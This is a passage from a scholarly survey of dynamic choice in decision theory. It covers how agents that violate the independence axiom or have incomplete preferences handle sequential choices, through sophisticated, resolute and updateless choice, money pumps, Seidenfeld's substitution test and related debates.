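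The agent pays $10 to remove its option of taking the million at the second choice. With the values above, it would pay much more than $10. It would accept a 9.7% chance of $5 million in place of the 10% chance, since the smaller chance is still worth about 5.10, against 5.06 for going on. Rabinowicz lists avoiding information as a further drawback, as when the maximin agent pays not to see a coin.

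As in the coin tree, the sophisticated agent can answer that the better plan was never feasible. Gustafsson's objection to that answer applies here too, since only the agent's own preferences keep the agent from following the plan. As for the fee, the agent has to say it is a prejudice to think that more options or information can never harm a rational person.

R. A. Briggs raised this kind of difficulty against Buchak, who had argued that both sophisticated and resolute choice can show that risk-weighted agents are rational over time. Briggs argued that sophisticated choice cannot show this, because it leads these agents to choose sequences of acts that are worse by their own standards than others in the decision tree.

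Buchak's reply draws on a comparison between one agent at two times and two people who each choose one act. Two people may each choose sensibly, given what the other will do, and still end up with a pair of acts that is worse than another pair. That doesn't by itself show that either was irrational. The agent at the start of the Allais tree is in the same position if its options are only the acts it can choose now, because it can't yet make the second choice. An agent that coordinated with its later self, as some may insist a single person should even if two strangers need not, would be close to a resolute agent, which would carry out the better plan and pay no fee.

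Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much unity over time one expects of an agent. It seems to show that the fee alone isn't proof that the preferences are irrational. But it is a weak defense of sophisticated agents, because it treats their later selves as other people whose choices they have to work around.

Briggs also objected that risk-weighted agents lose a useful way of simplifying decisions. An expected utility maximizer can solve the last choice in a tree, replace it with a single number, and use that number to evaluate the preceding choice. A risk-weighted agent cannot do this, because the value of each part of a plan depends on the rest of the plan. In the Allais tree, on its own the million is worth more than the gamble, but it contributes less to a plan that will probably end in nothing. Buchak granted that such objections identify real drawbacks of the theory but denied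 that they show it to be false.

In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), Rabinowicz proposes a compromise called wise choice. A wise agent foresees its later choices, but it may also adjust its later preferences to fit the plan it has adopted. To the extent that it can do this, it need not pay to bind itself to the plan. Wise choice requires giving up separability as a general rule, which brings it close to resolute choice, the defence McClennen prefers.

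### The charge that the test assumes independence

Seidenfeld's objection to sophisticated agents does not rest on fees or regrets, although Rabinowicz gives an example that involves both. Suppose that leaving costs $10 and leads to a branch with the same 11% chance event. If the event occurs, the agent can choose between the gamble and nothing. Since it would take the gamble, leaving is worth almost 5.26, and it leaves. Whether or not the event occurs, it will later wish it had gone on. If the event does not occur, it is $10 poorer than it would have been. If the event does occur, both of its options are worse than either option it would have had by going on.

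This is awkward, but McClennen pointed out that the regret need not last. The agent may go on to win $5 million, less $10, and it knows that on the other branch it would have settled for $1 million.

The objection that matters to Seidenfeld arises when cash replaces the gamble on the branch with the fee. Rabinowicz estimates that the agent ranks the gamble equal to roughly $600,000 to $700,000. An 11% chance of this amount is worth only 4.85, so leaving is now worse than going on, and the agent goes on. The agent fails the substitution test because swapping two options it ranks equal has changed which plan it accepts.

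McClennen replied that the test is too close to independence to support it. Independence implies that an agent who ranks the gamble and the cash equally must also rank an 11% chance of one equally with an 11% chance of the other. An agent who violates independence in this way already denies that the two options can be safely exchanged at a chance point, and so has no obvious reason to accept that they can be safely exchanged at a choice point that comes after a chance point.

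Independence concerns how the agent evaluates a mixture, while the substitution test also concerns what the agent expects itself to do. But a sophisticated agent treats a later choice it can predict as fixed, just like an outcome. When the only alternative to the gamble or the cash is clearly worse, the choice point makes no difference, so exchanging the gamble and the cash there is in effect exchanging them at a chance point. McClennen's charge is therefore strong unless the test has independent support.

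### Seidenfeld's proof

In his 1988 rejoinder, Seidenfeld tried to supply that support by deriving the test from two conditions that a sophisticated agent should already accept. One is ordering, which here means that a single ranking of plans determines what the agent accepts from any collection of feasible plans. The other is backward induction, or working backwards. Seidenfeld also assumed that the agent's preferences are stable, so that if it ranks two options equal at the start, it ranks them equal at every choice point.

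To apply the proof to the Allais tree, suppose the agent can take nothing at the start or go on to an 11% chance of choosing between the gamble and the cash. It ranks the gamble and the cash equal, so either is acceptable at the second choice. Working back from there, Seidenfeld concludes that going on to take the gamble and going on to take the cash are both acceptable plans at the start, but taking nothing is not. If a single ranking determines which plans are acceptable, two plans that are both acceptable in the same decision must rank equal.

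Under ordering, equal rank is transitive, so an agent can make any number of such exchanges, at different choice points, without changing a plan's rank. Ordering also implies that plans of equal rank are acceptable in the same circumstances, as the substitution test requires.

If the proof is sound, McClennen's charge fails, and no one can violate independence, keep a complete ranking and work backwards all at once. But the proof implies that the agent in the example ranks the two plans equally, and that agent values a 10% chance of $5 million at 5.26 and an 11% chance of the cash at 4.85, so it prefers the former.

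### Three ways to predict a later tie

Rabinowicz (1995; English version 1997) argues that the proof goes wrong at the claim that both plans are acceptable at the start. To work backwards, the agent has to predict what it will do at the second choice, but its preferences do not settle that choice. He considers three ways of handling the tie, and the proof fails on each.

Suppose first that the agent carries out a plan it has begun unless it has a positive reason to depart from it. Both plans are then feasible, because the agent will take whichever option it sets out to take, the cash or the gamble. Since it can count on carrying out either plan, it will choose the one it prefers, which is worth 5.26. The plan to take the cash is therefore feasible but not acceptable. Because the two plans are not both acceptable in the same decision, we cannot infer that they rank equally. Rabinowicz notes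 that Seidenfeld seems unwilling to assume that agents stick to their plans in this way.

An agent might instead predict that it is equally likely to take either option when they tie. Then the only plan it can choose at the start is to go on and take one or the other. It cannot count on carrying out either specific plan, so neither is feasible, and therefore neither is acceptable. The proof fails at the same step, but for a different reason.

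This step of the proof works if a plan counts as feasible whenever the agent might carry it out. But the agent should then value a plan by what is likely to happen if it starts the plan, including the chance that it will abandon the plan later. Whichever plan it starts, it has a 5% chance of $5 million and a 5.5% chance of the cash, which is worth about 5.04 with the values used here. So the two plans have the same value and both are acceptable, as Seidenfeld wanted.

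The problem is now with the ordering condition, because the value of a plan depends on which other options are available. If the second choice no longer includes the gamble, an agent that plans to take the cash can be sure of taking it, and the value of that plan falls from 5.04 to 4.85. If the second choice no longer includes the cash instead, the value of the plan to take the gamble rises to 5.26. Suppose leaving at the start is worth slightly more than 4.85. The agent then goes on if the second choice includes the gamble, with or without the cash, and leaves if it includes only the cash. No single ranking of plans produces this behaviour, so a sophisticated agent that violates independence has no reason to accept the ordering condition as the proof uses it.

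The agent still fails the test under all three treatments, as Seidenfeld said it would. But Rabinowicz concludes that ordering and backward induction do not by themselves make this failure a fault.

### Tie-breaks, stability and called-off acts

Three short papers in *Theory and Decision* continued the argument in 2000. In *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, Seidenfeld (2000) replied that Rabinowicz had overlooked the assumption of stable preferences. His reply starts from the fact that a single choice cannot reveal indifference. Someone who takes an apple rather than an orange may prefer the apple, or may have been indifferent and just picked one. Theorists need a rule for breaking ties to tell these cases apart.

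The Allais tree shows why tie-breaking matters. If leaving at the start is worth 5.06, the agent goes on when its rule for ties selects the gamble at the second choice, which makes going on worth 5.26, and leaves when the rule selects the cash, which makes going on worth 4.85. The rule should not matter to an agent that is truly indifferent between the gamble and the cash, but here it changes the agent's first choice. Seidenfeld's result is that, when an agent with such preferences works backwards, its ranking of the two options must change at certain choice points. The indifference is not stable, so cases like Rabinowicz's would fall outside the proof and could not refute it.

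Rabinowicz answered this with an account of what stable preferences are. The agent in the tree can argue that its own preferences are stable. At the start it ranks the gamble and the cash equal as prizes to receive outright, and it will rank them equal again if it reaches the second choice. It does not rank an 11% chance of one equal to an 11% chance of the other, but it has held that view from the beginning, so nothing has changed over time. If stability also requires the agent to be indifferent at the start about which of the two it will take later, then stability already includes the part of independence that the agent rejects.

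Seidenfeld (2000), in *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts*, tried to separate these assumptions by distinguishing four objects that an agent can rank. In the Allais tree, they are:

| What the agent compares | Example |
|---|---|
| Called-off acts, which lapse unless an event occurs | The gamble or the cash if the 11% event occurs, and nothing otherwise |
| Constant acts | The gamble or the cash outright |
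| Hypothetical acts | The gamble or the cash, on the supposition that the event occurs |
| Later constant acts | The gamble or the cash, once the event has occurred |

If the agent does not care about the chance event in itself, supposing that it occurs should not change how the agent ranks the gamble and the cash. If its preferences are stable over time, it should rank them the same way once the event has occurred. Neither step uses independence, which is needed only to link the ranking of constant acts to the ranking of called-off acts. An agent can therefore accept both assumptions, rank the gamble and the cash equal in the last three rows, and still prefer the called-off gamble to the called-off cash.

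Seidenfeld argues that this combination is inconsistent. He constructs a sequential decision in which two called-off acts are both admissible, so the agent may choose either, even though it strictly prefers one. This improves on the charge of instability because he grants that, in a clear sense, the agent's preferences have not changed.

Its force depends on what makes a plan admissible. If a plan is admissible whenever the agent could carry it out without choosing against its preferences at any step, the plan to take the cash qualifies, because the agent has no objection to the cash when it reaches the second choice. But for a sophisticated agent that sticks to its plans when options tie, only the plan to take the gamble was admissible, because it was the better of two feasible plans. For an agent that expects to pick at random, neither plan was admissible. The disagreement is again about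 how an agent should predict its own choice between tied options.

### Choosing between equals

Katie Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* identifies this as the central issue and finds Seidenfeld's argument stronger as a result. Steele compares Levi's theory with cumulative prospect theory, which gives up independence and is a successor to Kahneman and Tversky's theory. The article rejects Hammond's argument for the axioms of expected utility theory and replaces it with a related one, a form of Dutch Book that unfolds over time. Seidenfeld's argument is still relevant to theorists who deny that such sure losses are important, because it separates theories that give up independence from theories that give up ordering.

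One reason to agree that ties are central is that no prediction about how they will be broken is neutral for an agent that violates independence. Doody (2023), in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking*, found that a risk-averse agent of Buchak's kind is often not permitted to settle a tie by tossing a coin. In the Allais tree, the gamble and the cash are each worth 83.3, but a fair coin toss between them is worth only 81, so the agent would rather pick one outright. By contrast, when the agents that Bradley and Stefánsson defend dislike unknown chances, they strictly prefer a coin toss between two equally ranked bets to either bet. For both kinds of agent, the way a tie is broken affects how good the result is.

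Sticking to the plan when options tie is more attractive, since it never requires the agent to act against its preferences at the time. But the agent then takes the gamble only because it planned to, and a choice that depends on an earlier plan violates separability. Although the violation is small, respect for separability was what distinguished sophisticated choice from resolute choice.

The policy also fails as soon as the options are no longer tied, as it did for the maximin agent choosing between bets and cash. Raising the cash at the second choice by $1,000 lowers the value of going on from 5.26 to just over 4.85, so making one later option slightly better makes the whole branch considerably worse. Gustafsson's dominance argument for independence relies on the same point.

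Steele nevertheless thinks Seidenfeld's conclusion can be resisted. The exchange with Rabinowicz suggests that an opponent might do so by accepting that the value of continuing depends on every option available later, including those the agent may not take. Such an agent still has a complete ranking of prizes and of simple gambles. It gives up only a ranking of plans that stays fixed whatever else is in the tree. This seems consistent, but it weakens one attraction of dropping independence, which was that the agent could keep a complete ranking to guide all its choices.

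The substitution test therefore still distinguishes two kinds of agent, even if failing it is not a contradiction. An agent that follows Levi's rule doesn't need to predict how it will choose between options it ranks equal, because the choice doesn't affect the plan's value. An agent that violates independence does need to predict this, and its first choice may depend on the prediction.

This advantage does not extend to incomparable options. Suppose Levi's agent can stop with 0.45 or toss a coin. Heads gives it bet B, and tails gives it a choice between bet A and a sure 0.4. If the agent will take A, tossing is worth 0.5 on every function. If it will take the sure 0.4, tossing is worth between 0.325 and 0.575, depending on the function. So this agent also has to predict a later choice that its preferences leave open.

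## Violating independence while sticking to a plan

A sophisticated agent that violates independence sometimes settles for less because it expects to abandon the best plan halfway. A resolute agent avoids this loss by carrying out the plan. McClennen answered Seidenfeld in *Ordering and Independence* (1988) and set out this approach at length in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). On McClennen's view, an agent should compare all the plans in the tree at the start, adopt the best one, and follow it at each later choice. The agent keeps its complete ranking of gambles and may violate independence, but it gives up separability.

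Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, breaks the procedure into four steps. The agent lists every plan in the tree, works out the probability of each outcome under each plan, picks the plan with the best set of probabilities, and follows it throughout. In the Allais tree, a resolute agent takes the gamble instead of the million at the second choice.

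### Risks the agent has already borne

This behaviour needs a reason, because the branch that made the gamble attractive is no longer possible by the time the agent takes it. Machina (1989) offered one in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. An agent whose preferences violate independence regards a risk it has run as something it has consumed. That past risk still affects what the agent prefers now, much as someone who has eaten a large lunch may want a light dinner.

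Machina's best-known example is a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. Abigail wins the toss. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would face the same choice as before and want to toss again. But she gives Abigail the treat, because Benjamin has had his chance.

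Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes. Once the tree distinguishes them, she no longer needs to consider the branch that the toss ruled out, and her preferences no longer violate independence. The reply seems right about the mother but fits the Allais tree less well, since an agent that escapes an 89% chance of nothing ends up with the same money whether or not it ever ran that risk. We can describe those outcomes as different only if we assume that the agent cares about having run the risk.

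### What an option is worth at a later choice

If Machina is right, a resolute agent does have preferences at a later choice, and they depend on the rest of the tree. Wakker works out what they must be, using an example equivalent to a fair coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the agent chooses among an even chance of $112, an even chance of $100, and $40 for certain. If it lands tails, the agent has only the last two options. The values below come from cumulative prospect theory with commonly used estimates.

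| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $112 | Even chance of $100 | 26.0 |
| $40 | $40 | 25.7 |
| Even chance of $112 | $40 | 25.6 |
| Even chance of $100 | Even chance of $100 | 24.2 |
| Even chance of $100 | $40 | 23.9 |
| $40 | Even chance of $100 | 23.9 |

The agent plans to gamble whether the coin lands heads or tails. Without the $112 gamble, the best remaining plan is to take $40 either way, which is the only plan without risk. The agent therefore takes the $40 on heads.

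Other theorists had usually held the choice on the lost branch fixed. They would assume that the agent still intended to gamble on tails, and on that assumption the $100 gamble beats the $40 on heads, by 24.2 to 23.9. Wakker objects that the value of the $40 would then depend on the $112 gamble, since only the presence of that gamble made gambling on tails part of the best plan. On Wakker's alternative, the agent values an option by the best complete plan that contains it:

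value of an option now = the highest value of any plan that combines it with some choice on the lost branch.

Wakker proves that choosing the option with the highest value on this measure always agrees with the resolute plan. A resolute agent can therefore act on a well-defined preference at each point in the tree, but that preference depends on choices it never had to make.

This has a practical drawback, because the agent's decision today depends, in principle, on everything that might have happened to it but did not. Machina suggested that the agent could ignore events from long ago once their influence has faded. Wakker assumes resolute choice without defending it, and invites readers who dislike the result to treat it as an argument against resolute choice.

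### Which tests a resolute agent passes

No one can money-pump a resolute agent, as *Money Pump with Foresight* also grants. One plan in the decision tree is to refuse every offer. An agent that prefers more money to less ranks that plan above the one that leaves it with the same goods and less money, so it never follows the losing plan.

For the same reason, the agent never ends up with a dominated plan. In the tree where heads brings bet B and tails brings a choice between bet A and a sure 0.4, a resolute maximin agent takes A on tails and so follows the plan worth 0.5, the best in the tree. A resolute agent also would not pay to avoid free information, because it can always plan to look and then do what it would have done without looking.

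The substitution test is harder for a resolute agent to pass. A maximin agent is indifferent between bet A and a sure 0.25. But if the sure 0.25 replaces A on tails, the agent no longer wants to toss the coin, whether it is resolute or sophisticated.

The resolute agent can answer that it ranks A and the sure 0.25 equal only when it considers them on their own. After a toss that might have brought B, A belongs to a plan worth 0.5 and the sure 0.25 belongs to a plan worth 0.25, so the agent prefers A by Wakker's measure. Options that are equal by this measure belong to equally good plans, so swapping them cannot change whether the agent tosses.

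This answer is better than the sophisticated agent's because a resolute agent doesn't have to predict how it will break ties. It decides how to break them when it adopts the plan, and it can rank all plans in one fixed order. But the answer works only if a branch that can no longer occur is allowed to affect how the agent ranks its remaining options. Someone who accepts separability will say that A and the sure 0.25 are still equal after the toss.

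### Gustafsson's dilemma

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks what a resolute agent prefers when the time comes to carry out its plan. Suppose the coin has landed tails and the maximin agent must choose between A and the sure 0.4. If it still prefers the 0.4, it acts against its preference by taking A. That preference is supposed to reflect everything the agent cares about, so nothing seems left to justify the choice. If the agent now prefers A, adopting the plan has changed its preferences, and avoiding trouble this way does not show that the original preferences were rational.

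Gustafsson adds that if an agent can change its preferences by adopting a plan, it has an extra option at the start, which the decision tree should include. If that option is then made costly enough, the agent will not use it and is back in the original problem. The same applies to an agent that can make itself unable to depart from its plan, as Ulysses did.

A resolute agent might instead say that it cares about keeping to its plans, so that "A, as planned" and "0.4, contrary to plan" are different outcomes. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because having adopted a plan is not by itself a reason to follow it. The criticism is convincing for cyclic preferences. A professor who resolves to refuse the dean's offers prefers the new contract both when making the resolution and when the dean calls.

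Before the toss, the maximin agent prefers taking A on tails to taking the 0.4. If it sticks to the plan, it does what it earlier wanted itself to do. Resolute choice is therefore easier to justify for an agent that violates independence than for one with cyclic preferences, though one can still ask why an earlier preference should override a present one.

### Plans, selves and desires

Machina's view suggests a way out of the dilemma. Gustafsson takes the agent's real preference at the later choice to be the one it would have if it faced the same options with no history. But an agent that evaluates whole plans never had that preference about a choice with this history. It prefers the 0.4 chance to A when nothing came before, but prefers A when heads would have given it B. It has held both preferences from the start, so it neither changes its mind nor acts against its preferences.

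The essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* objects that Gustafsson's case against resoluteness already relies on separability. If so, the case cannot persuade someone who rejects separability. Gustafsson also argues that lost opportunities are sunk costs. But the usual reason for ignoring sunk costs is that they cannot affect what the agent gets from now on, and a defender of resolute choice denies that this is all that matters.

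Another reply treats the agent's earlier and later selves as partners who do better by cooperating. The philosopher David Gauthier, whose argument Gustafsson discusses, holds that an agent has reason to carry out a plan if doing so leaves it better off than it would have been without the plan. This reply works in the version of the Allais tree where leaving costs $10. If the same chance events decide the prizes whether the agent leaves or goes on, the later self holds the gamble, whereas without the plan it would have held the same gamble minus $10.

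This argument doesn't work in the coin tree. Without the plan, the agent would have stopped with 0.45. With the plan, it holds B on heads and A on tails, and once the coin has landed it values either bet, on its own, at 0.25. So neither later self gains by its own standards, and only the agent before the toss prefers the plan. Even where both selves gain, Gustafsson replies that never having made the plan is no longer an option when the agent reaches the second choice. The agent can then only follow the plan or take what it now prefers.

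Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that an agent's ends should be measured by its more basic desires. Decision theorists usually say that rational agents take the best means to their ends, and measure those ends by preferences over options, an assumption the two sides often share. On Thoma's view, an agent's preferences at a given moment can misrepresent its desires, and when they do, it may be rational to act against those preferences. Gustafsson's premise that an agent must not choose against its preference would then hold only for preferences that represent its desires accurately.

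Thoma criticizes arguments that an agent benefits from adopting a strategy of acting against its preferences, as when a person resolves to resist temptation. These arguments fail if success is measured by preferences, and they are mostly unnecessary if it is measured by desires, because the desires themselves can explain why the agent should resist. On Thoma's account, separability binds only agents that want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across settings. Other agents are free to respect it or not. Resolute choice is therefore permissible for many agents, but McClennen needed a stronger conclusion to establish it as the way a rational agent handles its violations of independence.

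### Updateless agents and a couple choosing a city

An updateless agent treats everything it learns the way a resolute agent treats the result of a coin toss. After an observation, it still cares about the possibilities the observation ruled out, and it follows the policy that was best from its perspective before the observation. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, the researcher Scott Garrabrant uses this idea to defend violations of independence.

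Garrabrant's example treats a married couple, Alice and Bob, as one agent. Alice prefers Atlanta to Boston, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much better than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. The couple evaluate a prospect by the geometric mean of their expected utilities, which is the square root of the product. This favours prospects that leave neither of them badly off. Suppose that Alice's utilities for Atlanta, Boston and California are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and Bob's are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.

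| Prospect | Alice | Bob | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Boston | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

If California were impossible, they would choose Boston. With an 80% chance of California, they plan to choose Atlanta if the job falls through, because Bob already does well in expectation. Mixing the same chance of California into both options reverses their preference, so they violate independence.

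An exploiter might wait until the job falls through and then offer them Boston for a penny. They refuse. They still count the possible worlds where Bob got the job and did very well, so they are content with Atlanta. Garrabrant adds that even if they had never discussed what to do without the job, they could ask which plan they would have made and follow it. This makes resolute choice less dependent on any act of commitment, which answers Gustafsson's objection that merely having adopted a plan is no reason to follow it.

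The example combines the geometric mean, which produces the violation of independence, with updatelessness, which keeps that violation from costing the couple money. The two are separable, since an agent can be updateless and still satisfy independence by ranking whole policies by expected utility. Much of the example's appeal also comes from fairness between two people. Garrabrant thinks a single person may treat different kinds of preference in the same way, but it is less obvious that a person's taste for the sea should be compensated when their taste for city life has been well satisfied.

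### The 2026 debate on LessWrong

In a separate comment from 2022, Garrabrant argued that every argument for utility theory assumes that agents stop caring about the possibilities their observations rule out. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, builds on that comment. It starts from Hammond's result that an agent must satisfy independence if it carries out its plans and respects separability. The essay argues that carrying out plans is enough to prevent money pumps, so an agent can drop separability, violate independence and remain safe. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before finding that geometry can be consistent without it.

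The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised four objections, one of them to the essay's claim that sophisticated agents are also immune to money pumps. He argued that these agents sometimes knowingly pay for something they could have kept for free, which is all that a money pump requires. The author conceded this and added a note that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not, so the essay's case now depends on resolute choice.

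Thornley also objected to the essay's use of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory as evidence that independence is too strong a requirement, because their inventors meant to describe how people actually choose. The author replied that theorists with different aims had all chosen to relax independence. This agreement may show that independence describes people badly, but it is weak evidence about what rationality requires.

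Thornley pointed to Gustafsson's dilemma about resolute choice. The author called the dilemma powerful and answered that an agent can have one preference about its whole path through the decision tree and keep it at every point. This is the same as Machina's reply, and it works if and only if the case against separability does.

Thornley's remaining objection was that the usual Allais choices may not violate independence. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is more disappointing than getting nothing when that was likely anyway, so the two are different outcomes. The author replied that anyone who can redescribe outcomes this freely can make any behaviour satisfy independence, which leaves the axiom with no content. Gustafsson answers this by counting two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, so one may redescribe an outcome only to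 reflect something an agent may reasonably care about. That restores content to the axiom, but people who disagree about what is reasonable to care about will disagree about which choices violate it.

Another commenter found a problem in the essay's defence of the Allais choices. The author had argued that a large safety net lets an agent take more risk, but people do the opposite in Allais's puzzle. They play safe when the part common to both gambles pays $1 million, and take the risk when it pays nothing.

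### Do growth-rate maximizers violate independence?

The essay's main example of a resolute agent comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. This agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. If its gains and losses are proportional to its wealth, it acts as if its utility were the logarithm of wealth. If they are fixed amounts, it maximizes expected money. According to the author, this agent violates independence because how it evaluates one gamble depends on the rest of the process.

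Critics replied that an agent maximizing the expected logarithm of its final wealth would behave in nearly the same way while satisfying independence. With $100, this agent would refuse an even chance of gaining $50 or losing $40, because the possible results, $150 and $60, have a geometric mean of about $95, less than the $100 it already has. With $10,000, it would accept, because the stakes are small compared with its wealth. The agent has the same preferences over final wealth in both cases but starts with different amounts.

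The author answered that the two agents do choose differently. If the same bet recurs with fixed stakes, the growth-rate agent accepts it even when it has $100, though three losses in a row would then leave it $20 in debt. As one critic argued, an agent that wants its wealth to grow over the long run has good reason to avoid that risk, so where the two agents differ, the logarithmic one seems to serve that goal better.

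Another critic thought that the theory gives up completeness instead, because no single transformation of wealth handles both proportional and fixed stakes, which leaves some gambles without a common scale. The author replied by applying a different transformation to each kind of stake. Whoever is right, the example is a poor illustration of resolute choice, because an agent with logarithmic utility that reconsidered at every step, looking only at what could still happen, would make the same bets it had planned. The author would need a case in which the agent keeps to its plan even though reconsidering its remaining options would lead it to choose differently.

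### What an ambiguity-averse agent expects to learn

*Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill 2020) defends maximin agents without asking them to give up separability. Its example is an investor in a drug company whose product has a one-in-three chance of regular performance and unknown chances of good or bad performance. Like Ellsberg's subjects, she would rather bet on "regular" than on "good", but would also rather bet on "good or bad" than on "regular or bad".

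Suppose she then learns that the performance was not bad. In both pairs, her choice is now between a bet on "regular" and a bet on "good". If she respects separability, she must choose the same bet in both, so at least one choice will conflict with her original preferences. Hill points out that this argument depends on her expecting to learn exactly whether the performance was bad. If she thought the company might also announce nothing, she was planning for two situations. She may prefer "regular" after hearing that the performance was not bad, and "good or bad" after hearing nothing. Her original preference then agrees with what she would want in one of those situations, which Hill argues is enough for consistency.

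This reply is not available when the agent knows the whole tree, as money-pump arguments assume. For that case, Hill proves that a consistent agent's set of probabilities must be rectangular, which roughly means that its judgements after each possible piece of news can vary separately. In the coin tree, a rectangular agent allows that E might have probability 0.75 after heads and 0.25 after tails, which is a strange thing to believe if it knows the coin has nothing to do with E. Getting B on heads and A on tails is then worth only 0.25 in the worst case, so the agent stops with 0.45 and has no plan to abandon. It avoids the conflict by no longer seeing that the two bets offset each other.

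Hill also applies the approach to free information. On this account, an ambiguity-averse agent refuses information only if receiving it would spoil other information the agent expected, in which case the refused information was not really free.

### Researchers who want to abandon their own rule

Statisticians face a practical version of the problem when they choose a decision rule before seeing their data. One common standard is minimax regret, which means choosing the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. A rule's regret is how far it falls short of what someone who knew the truth could achieve.

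Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, develop an example from the econometrician Jörg Stoye. A researcher must choose between two treatments after a trial in which the old one succeeded in 550 of 1,000 patients and the new one in 99 of 100. The minimax-regret rule in effect compares successes minus failures, which is 100 for the old treatment and 98 for the new one, so it picks the old treatment. Yet the success rates are 55% and 99%, a gap of 44 percentage points with a standard error of about 2. Lim and Park show that the only beliefs that would justify following the rule put the true gap at about 2.3 percentage points.

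A resolute researcher would have to prescribe the old treatment anyway. In the rule's defence, its guarantee covers all possible samples, and this sample is almost impossible. A fair coin assigns each patient to a treatment, so a split of 1,000 to 100 lies about 27 standard deviations from an even one. But Lim and Park find that the rule also has a non-negligible probability of conflicting with an ordinary statistical test in less extreme samples, especially when success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

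In the second example, a researcher has two studies of a policy, and the minimax-regret rule uses only the one whose population is more like the target population. That study found a tiny negative effect, so the rule rejects the policy, even though the other study found a positive effect large enough to suggest a benefit even after a generous allowance for differences between the populations.

Lim and Park recommend sophisticated rather than resolute choice. The researcher predicts which standard they will use after seeing the data, and chooses a rule that they will still want to follow then. These cases challenge resolute choice because following the plan looks like ignoring evidence. A defender of resolute choice can reply that minimax regret was a poor way to rank plans. That may be true, but an agent that follows its plans whatever it learns will also carry out the bad ones.

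### Whether people carry out their plans

Experiments can test whether people are able to choose resolutely, but not whether it is rational to do so. John D. Hey and a co-author asked people to make two decisions about how to allocate a sum of money, with a random event in between. They classified most subjects as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated, and few as naive or as myopic (not looking ahead).

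Other studies are less favourable. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) tested four principles of choice over time with real money. The common ratio effect is the tendency to prefer a certain prize to a larger risky one, but to reverse that preference when the chances of both are reduced in the same proportion. They found that people violate timing independence, the principle that someone makes the same choice whether they choose before or after a chance event. A resolute person would satisfy this principle.

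Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) tested separability by giving three groups different histories before a decision, and found no evidence that the history affected the decision. If the subjects had given weight to past risks, as Machina's account allows, some effect might have appeared.

Satisfying independence does not guarantee that people are consistent over time, either. In *When Allais meets Ulysses* (2014), more than a quarter of the subjects satisfied independence in single choices but violated two of the principles for sequences of choices.

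## Money pumps against incomplete preferences and the rules that stop them

An agent that violates independence has to plan around its own later choices or carry out plans it would not otherwise follow. Incomplete preferences cause a different problem. An agent that cannot compare two options may take either, and a series of choices that its preferences permit can leave it with less than it had at the start.

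### A loss the agent may suffer but need not

Suppose an agent that follows the unanimity rule holds bet A (on E) and can swap it for bet B (against E). If it does, it can then swap B for A-minus, which is A less a fee of 0.01. The agent knows about both offers from the start.

The probability of E could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, so the agent cannot compare A with B, or B with A-minus. It may therefore swap A for B and then B for A-minus, which pays 0.01 less than A whether or not E occurs. Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it as part of a wider case for completeness.

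The loss can be much larger than 0.01, and almost as large as the most the bet can pay. The agent is permitted to swap A for B less a fee of 0.49, because that is slightly better than A if E has probability 0.25. It is then permitted to swap this for A less 0.98 in total fees, because that is slightly better than B less 0.49 if E has probability 0.75.

However, the agent does not have to accept the swaps. The professor with cyclic preferences preferred each new contract to the last, so those preferences were enough to lead the professor through the full cycle of trades. The agent with bet A does not prefer either swap to keeping what it has, and it can avoid the loss by refusing either one.

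Sami Petersen's essay *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit this. Petersen proves that agents with incomplete preferences can be unexploitable without any foresight, as long as their preferences contain no cycle in which they rank every option at least as high as the next and at least one strictly higher.

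Being unexploitable in this sense is not very reassuring, because an agent that tosses a coin whenever it cannot compare two options will accept both swaps a quarter of the time. To be safe, it needs a further rule for choosing between incomparable options.

Levi's second tier is one such rule. If security means the lowest expected utility, B scores 0.25 and A-minus scores 0.24, so an agent that has swapped A for B will keep B rather than swap it for A-minus. But these scores form a complete ranking, so when Levi's agent chooses between just two options by security, it chooses as a maximin agent would. It therefore escapes the pump by behaving as if it could compare the options.

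### Keeping what one has

A simpler rule is to swap only for something strictly better. Under this rule, an agent that holds A refuses B, so the pump never starts. The rule also resembles people's ordinary tendency to stay with the status quo. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) uses a rational analysis of incomplete preferences to help explain this and other apparent anomalies.

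The rule of swapping only for something strictly better fails when the second offer improves on A. Suppose the agent can again swap A for B, but can then swap B for A-plus, which is bet A with a bonus of 0.01. The agent prefers A-plus to A but can get it only through B, which it does not prefer to A. An agent that follows the rule therefore keeps A and misses a sure gain of 0.01.

This mirror case shows that caution is not enough. In the first tree the agent must avoid going through B to A-minus, and in the second it must not let its inability to compare A with B stop it from reaching something better than A. To do both, it has to consider more than the two options immediately available.

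### Never choosing below what one has turned down

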